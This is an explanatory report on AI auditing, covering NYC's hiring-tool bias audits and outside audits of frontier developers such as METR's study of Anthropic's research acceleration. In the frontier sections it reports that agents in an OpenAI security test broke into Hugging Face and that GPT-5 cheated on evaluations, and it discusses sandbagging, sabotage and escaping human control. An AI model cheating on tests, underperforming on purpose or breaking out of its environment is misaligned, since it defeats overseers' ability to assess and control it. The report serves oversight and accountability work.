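In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a tool passes 20% of 100,000 men and 19% of 80,000 women, the ratio is high, at 0.95, but z is above 5. The difference is almost certainly real, though it may be too small to matter much to any one applicant. Readers need both figures, because the ratio measures the size of a gap and z measures the strength of the evidence for it. Local Law 144 doesn't require z, but employers must publish the numbers of applicants along with the ratio, so anyone can calculate it.

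### What the ratio leaves out

The audit does not test validity, which is whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose CVs at random would be useless, but given enough applicants its impact ratio would be close to 1. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that civil rights law requires any screening device to be valid in this sense. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. Validity also matters when a ratio is low. A low ratio for men may be justified if the hospital needs nurses with a particular licence and fewer men hold it, but a low ratio for women probably isn't justified if the tool marks down career breaks that have nothing to do with nursing.

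The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. If the ranking tool marks down candidates over 60 or candidates with disabilities, the published results will not show it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. Local Law 144 would not have required an audit of that software to examine age.

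Many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants are left out because their sex or ethnicity is unknown. If 25 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 0.79. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that missing data could often hide a ratio below four-fifths in the published audits.

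Small groups are hard to assess even with complete data. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's numbers and give a reason. This avoids misleading ratios but leaves the smallest groups with the least scrutiny. An audit that compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate makes about twenty comparisons, so even a perfectly fair tool would probably show a statistically significant gap or two by chance.

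Larger categories can hide a problem too. In another of the city's examples, which scores "culture fit", the ratio is 0.82 for women as a whole but 0.33 for Asian women. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so an auditor would want more data before blaming the tool, but would not have known to look without the categories that combine sex and race. Auditing firms recognise some of these limits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), which draws on one firm's experience of building software for these audits, lists the choice of metrics, the coverage of different groups and the reliability of the data among the problems encountered.

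### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues ran the best-known study of whether employers comply. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, which the researchers had drawn at random from a list mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for an audit report and a notice about the use of a hiring tool. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask what they had missed, which turned up two more reports.

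The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and employers had only had a few months to comply.

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, covering July 2023 to early November 2024, found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, according to an industry report cited in the study, but much of that software may not rank or score applicants. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, replacing it, so readers could not tell whether the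 results had improved unless someone had saved the old copy.

The published results look good, but they may be unrepresentative. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, and the auditors among them said that in their experience many of the tools on sale, and possibly most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then decided not to publish it. One employer published a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and took it down before the students began their search. It may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

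Sixteen interviews can't establish how often employers withhold audits, and auditors who want more business have some reason to describe the market as full of bad tools. But if employers publish mainly the favourable audits, the published ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's commissioner at the time, had treated the low number as reassuring. She told the city council in June 2025 that there had been few complaints and that the department took an "education-first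 approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. The staff made only 12 calls, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, so the exact percentage means little. But since nine of the 12 calls didn't get through, a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

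The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures. The department had mostly not used its own investigation procedure or the city technology office available to help it.

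The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, closer reviews of audits and more help from the technology office. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The refusals seem more important than the promises, because most rejected candidates do not know that a tool ranked them and so do not know to complain.

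### Breaking the law or outside it?

Few employers have published audits, but Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know whether most of the others are breaking the law. They call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no audit that outsiders can find might not use a hiring tool at all, might use one in a way that the law doesn't cover, or might have published its audit on a page that nobody can find. It might also be breaking the law because it has never heard of the law, is using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or has an audit that it prefers to keep private.

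The study therefore shows only that between about 5% and 100% of employers using tools that the law covers complied with the duty to publish an audit. The figure is about 5% if all 267 employers with New York jobs were using such tools, and 100% if only the 14 that published audits were.

The replies from employers give some support to the second reading. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. But the employers were deciding for themselves whether the law applied, and those that were breaking it had good reason not to answer.

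The definition makes it easy for an employer to conclude that its tool is exempt. The department narrowed it in December 2022, to give it "greater focus", though it later widened the range of techniques covered. Groves and colleagues attribute the narrowing to industry lobbying, and conclude that the narrower definition led most companies to consider their tools exempt. An employer that uses the CV company's reviewers could claim that a person makes every decision and that the ranking is only one factor. The internal auditor found that half of those reviews took less than ten seconds, so the ranking probably determines the outcome in practice, even though the employer's policy would not show this.

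The Comptroller's findings can't settle why other employers published no audit, because the 32 companies had all published one. They show that an employer can publish an audit and still not comply, and they suggest that some breaches went unnoticed. Together with the auditors' accounts of clients that kept their results private, this makes it likely that at least some employers without a published audit are breaking the law. Employers' discretion probably explains many of the other cases, but no one can say how many.

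The city could find out by drawing a random sample of employers with New York jobs, asking each one which tools it uses and how it weighs their output, and requesting records of recent decisions. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

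### When nobody has to act

A bias audit helps candidates only if someone acts on its findings. The CV company's managers have to respond to their internal auditor's findings, but Local Law 144 has no such requirement, so the hospital can publish its ratio of 0.75 without finding out why women pass less often, repairing the tool or explaining why it keeps using it.

The law instead relies on other people to react to the published figures. Candidates might avoid employers with poor results, and those employers might then demand fairer tools from vendors. But the trained students often couldn't find the documents within half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply. Even candidates who understand the ratio may apply regardless of it because they need a job.

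The EEOC or a rejected candidate's lawyer could use a low impact ratio as evidence of discrimination, so an employer that publishes one takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by not publishing. A discrimination case can cost far more than a fine under Local Law 144, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If an employer thinks it has a one in a hundred chance of paying that maximum, the expected cost of not publishing is about $5,500 a year.

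Federal enforcement has also become less likely. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact law, the part of civil rights law covering practices that harm a group without intent to discriminate. Four-fifths comparisons are mainly useful as evidence under that law.

The city has become more active in 2026. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October he set out a strategy of enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and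 publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. In May, a council member proposed an AI oversight office inside the department to take complaints and recommend enforcement. But in August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement as quiet.

Stricter enforcement would produce more and better audits, but the hospital could still publish 0.75 and keep using its tool. Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it, so an employer can break the law through a tool's results alone. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits. The state's courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination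 claim, which gives employers a reason to test and fix their tools, but not to publish the results.

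## Audits of frontier developers

Suppose the CV company rents its language model from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A bias audit of the ranking tool might detect the language model's effect on the rankings, but it wouldn't show whether someone could steal the model, what the developer uses it for internally, or who decided that it was safe to sell. Some researchers therefore want outside auditors to examine the developers as well as their models.

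### What a test of the product misses

Outsiders who test a public product see only released models. The developer's employees may already be using a newer one, perhaps to help build its successor. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, had access to data on such models when it studied Anthropic's progress in 2026. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers one of the most useful dates in that study to be the day a model became available to most employees, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

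Including the latest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. One could still have argued from the public models alone that there had been a single jump and no lasting change.

AI systems can also do harm before release. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Testing OpenAI's public chatbot would not have shown how well the company isolated those agents.

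Security and management are just as hard to judge from outside. Questioning a chatbot cannot reveal whether an employee could copy the model onto a drive and steal it. It might reveal that the chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not whether managers knew this and released it anyway.

### A proposal for auditing whole companies

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed company-wide audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, an outside body rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards. This requires deep but secure access to non-public information. The paper counts a general-purpose model as "frontier"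 if it is no more than a year behind the best.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as a customer using a model for cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a model making errors or pursuing the wrong goal
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or chatbots that make self-harm easier.

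For each risk, auditors would look at the developer's software, computing hardware and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator tests one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company keeps a version without those refusals for its own staff.

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop customers from using its model to attack computer networks. The auditors first agree the scope of the audit and how much confidence it should give. They choose their own tests, because the developer could pick ones it knows it will pass. Depending on the level of confidence agreed, they might inspect the model's internals, training records and the minutes of safety meetings, and interview staff. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft report but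 should have no influence over the conclusions.

The final report includes the audit's scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any recommendations. The developer's board gets the full text, and the public may get a redacted version. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, since a new model or a change to the safeguards could make the finding outdated.

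The proposal by Brundage and colleagues has 48 authors, some of whom work at METR, the AI Underwriting Company (which runs the AIUC-1 certificate) or other organisations that evaluate AI. These organisations could gain work or influence if developers adopted the proposal. Not all the authors endorsed every claim in it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can range from a few tests on a model the developer supplies to a search for evidence that the developer is lying. To help readers tell such audits apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

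| Level | Access and evidence | Confidence it supports | Where they recommend it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine a particular system | Limited; this is the best current practice | As a starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess its risks more fully | Greater, and about the company as well as the system | As a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
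| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine all the relevant systems, processes and risks | High, though not enough to rule out serious deception | In early trials, because it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors have enough evidence to detect a company that is trying to mislead them | High enough to rule out deception that would materially change the findings | In later trials, after more research |

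In the cyberattack example, auditors at AAL-1 might attack the model and read the developer's description of its safeguards. They would have to assume that customers get the version they tested. At AAL-2 they could check this against the developer's records, and ask whether its own staff use a model without the safeguards. At AAL-4 they would have to establish that the developer has no hidden model. Nobody can do this yet, partly because it would probably mean accounting for all of the developer's computing power.

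The levels resemble the limited and reasonable assurance that accountants give, but they also differ from one another in how much of the company the auditors examine. A clean AAL-1 result covers one system, and the developer can't use it as even weak evidence that the whole company is safe, because the auditors may not have examined the rest.

Higher levels presumably take longer, since auditors have to confirm for themselves claims they would otherwise accept. METR's study of Anthropic, which dealt with only one risk, took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

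### Capability tests, compliance reviews and claim checks

People use the word "audit" for three different kinds of work on frontier AI. In a capability test, evaluators examine a model before its release to find out what it can do. In a compliance review, they check whether a company follows its own safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities to watch for and what to do about them. In a claim check, they compare a particular statement with the evidence for it.

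METR tested the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 to help assess whether it, or models soon after it, could cause a catastrophic loss of human control. A model might deliberately do badly in such tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the evaluators used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped them conclude that the model was unlikely to be holding back. The review also found many cases of GPT-5 cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though that confidence depended partly on OpenAI answering honestly, as one would expect at AAL-1.

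A capability test becomes an audit only when someone compares the result with a limit. Many of these limits are in developers' own safety frameworks, so a compliance reviewer would check whether a developer ran its tests on time, whether any result crossed a threshold, and whether the developer then applied the safeguards it had promised. A developer with an undemanding framework could easily pass such a review.

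METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an example of a claim check. Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report so that METR could judge the argument on more evidence than the public had. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) still lists such reviews separately from its pre-release test of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

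METR used to avoid the word "audit". In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its work at Anthropic in 2026 came closer to an audit.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic was using AI to speed up its research. This matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the result. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR asked whether Anthropic's internal capabilities had begun to grow faster and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI.

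Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR also held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and what its employees said.

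This access probably went beyond AAL-1 as defined in the January proposal. But METR studied only one risk, whereas an AAL-2 audit should give a fuller picture of the company.

METR measured the speed of progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the score rose by 10 points a year before and 19 points a year after, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

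| Basis of the estimate | Current speed, compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, which also draws on unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

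The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the later increase look too large. Not everyone on METR's team agreed on a doubling.

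The scores also come mostly from well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR warned that progress might be slower on messy work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

### How much of it was due to AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the current acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

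The evidence for this guess is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Brinsa notes that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Faster coding may not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers may still have to wait a week for a training run.

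METR also found no obvious bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is perhaps the most worrying finding, but readers can't easily check it because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He thinks they should have seen it coming, but because they didn't, they are less likely to have read their own fears into the data.

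### What Anthropic removed

The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

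Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The company did not immediately comment to Chan and Huamani. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, later wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and defended them for the same reason the company gave.

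The defence has some merit. If the details would help competitors accelerate, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was studying. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents evaluators as a way round this, since they can see what the company can't publish and then share their conclusions. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to keep the evidence secret, and it chose what to remove. METR could report where a redaction mattered, which made it harder to hide a finding. Even so, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

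Redactions do not have to be this heavy. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. The study of acceleration touched on how Anthropic trains its models, which is probably the information its competitors most want.

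### The wording of the August risk report

During the same eleven weeks, METR checked a claim that Anthropic had already published. The company's risk report of August 2026 covered February to July. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The public version of the risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. From one indicator in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97.

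"Not yet by a factor of 2" is technically accurate for 1.97, but a reader might well imagine 1.4. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still accepted the report's main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That is partly a compliance finding, because a company is supposed to take further steps when its models cross such a threshold.

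According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November, after reading the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

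Outsiders learned of METR's doubts on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models they concerned. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

### Why the comparison with financial audit is imperfect

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, who examine it in private and publish a conclusion. Financial auditing is a good model for protecting confidentiality, but a weaker one for deciding what counts as a correct answer.

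METR had no agreed method for measuring the speed of AI research, and its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices that experts could reasonably dispute. If a company promised to slow down once its rate of progress had doubled, an auditor could conclude either that it had reached that point or that it had not. Two competent accountants checking a company's sales should arrive at much the same figure, because they have detailed standards to apply and can match entries in the accounts with invoices and ask the bank to confirm the balance.

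Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results of behavioural tests on their models, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. She considers the companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that there are also no standards yet for what evaluators who work inside a developer should see, or how they should report their findings.

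Financial accounts also contain estimates, such as how many of a bank's borrowers will fail to repay, and auditors judge whether the method and assumptions behind them are sensible. An AI auditor could assess an estimate of risk in a similar way. But a bank's auditors can also compare its past estimates with the loans that later went bad, and there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI.

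Cotra therefore thinks that outside bodies should concentrate on producing evidence before they try to verify safety. They would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about a risk, testing them in several ways and publishing as much evidence as they can. Other researchers could then check the evaluators' reasoning, and developers could learn from one another. She cites METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in as a fairly successful example, though METR kept its prompts and code private. The heavily redacted study of Anthropic falls well short of this standard.

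### Starting with what companies claim

Auditors can check a frontier developer's claims before there is agreement on how much risk is acceptable. The first half of Brundage and colleagues' definition concerns these claims, and an auditor can compare them with the company's records. If a developer says that it tested every model before its staff could use it, the auditor needs only a list of the models, with the dates when each was tested and when staff first had access.

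METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows how much an auditor can find this way. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff who used the model. METR saw some of this evidence.

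METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", the kind of error an auditor can find without a theory of catastrophic risk.

METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR published this criticism in May, and by November it had concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

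The review seems to have had some effect on Anthropic. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed. A company that expects an outsider to check its figures also has a reason to calculate them carefully.

The main weakness of this approach is that the company decides what to claim. A cautious developer could publish only claims that are easy to defend, or so vague that no evidence could contradict them. Cotra writes that no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. To partly address this, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also apply regulations, industry best practices and criteria of their own. Laws could also require developers to make certain claims.

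An auditor also needs access to more than the published claim. The statement "not yet by a factor of 2" would have passed a check for literal accuracy, but METR could see that it understated the acceleration because METR had also read the private version and spent eleven weeks with the data.

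## Rules that call for outside auditors of frontier developers

METR could examine Anthropic only because the company agreed to it. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which no other American state does. California has written rules for AI auditors but doesn't make frontier developers hire one. The White House has obtained voluntary promises from six companies, and the EU, through a code of practice, asks for outside tests of the riskiest models.

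### Whom Illinois covers

The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the state's House of Representatives by 110 to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. It requires audits only of "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained an equally powerful model on investors' money would not need an audit, and the CV company, which rents its model, would not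 need one either.

The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to look at social effects too, such as chatbots that make self-harm easier, but the Illinois definition excludes harm that a chatbot does to many users in separate incidents.

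### What the auditor has to judge

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from its own staff's use of its models. The duty to hire an auditor every year starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.

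The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. This section covers the framework, public reports on new models, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The text limits the audit to this section, although some summaries, including Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours and the protection of whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could give a developer a clean report without checking either.

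Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons before staff use it widely. The auditor compares the test dates with the dates when staff gained access and finds that the developer kept its promise for eight of nine models. Staff used the ninth, the most capable, for three weeks before anyone tested it. The Act doesn't define "substantially", so one auditor might count eight out of nine as substantial compliance, while another might decide that the ninth model mattered more than the other eight together. Either way, the auditor would have to describe and explain the lapse if it was material, and recommend any improvements.

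The Act also sets no limit on acceptable risk. Developers set their own thresholds, so the audit is mainly a compliance review. The Act doesn't specify an AI Assurance Level either, so two developers could publish equally clean reports after audits of very different depth.

The ban on misleading statements could be harder to audit. If a developer published a phrase like "not yet by a factor of 2", the auditor would have to decide whether the phrase was a statement about catastrophic risk and whether it was materially misleading. The developer could reply that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time, which the Act accepts as a defence.

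Auditors must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Latham & Watkins suggest that developers prepare by naming a chief AI safety officer and writing down how staff should report incidents.

An auditor working in early 2028 would have only a few weeks of records under the new duties to test, so the audit could cover little more than the design of the controls, like a type 1 SOC 2 report. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could come much later.

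### What the public sees, and what a breach costs

The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

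Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Anthropic could probably have made many of the same redactions to METR's study under these rules, since details of how it trains its models are likely to be trade secrets.

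State officials may see no more of the report than the public does, because the Act doesn't give them a clear right to demand an unredacted copy. It requires the developer to send the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and it allows redactions even if they ask for access. Legislators do seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because another clause exempts any that officials hold from freedom of information requests.

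A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or publishes a misleading statement risks a penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the Attorney General can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year and 0.005% for one that brings in $20 billion.

The audit itself could cost about as much as the fine. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of AI credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A large developer might fear the published finding more than the fine. If an auditor reports that a company broke its own safety rules, customers and journalists can read the report, and the Attorney General can use it as a starting point for an investigation.

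### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws deal with auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 lets the state recognise expert auditors, and AB 1405 requires many auditors to register.

The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider, among other things, whether applicants have enough technical staff and how they manage conflicts of interest. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

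Developers can choose whether to use such an organisation, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer that uses one gains only a little legal protection. If somebody sues over harm from its model, a court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. An early version of the bill offered much more protection, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

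A later version would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that one set would have covered compliance with California law and another would have covered safety well beyond what that law requires. Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the duty to write these standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the change. It argues that companies can show responsibility through impact assessments and risk management programmes, without the problems it sees in third-party audits.

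Without those standards, applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicants are good enough. Two approved organisations could use different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

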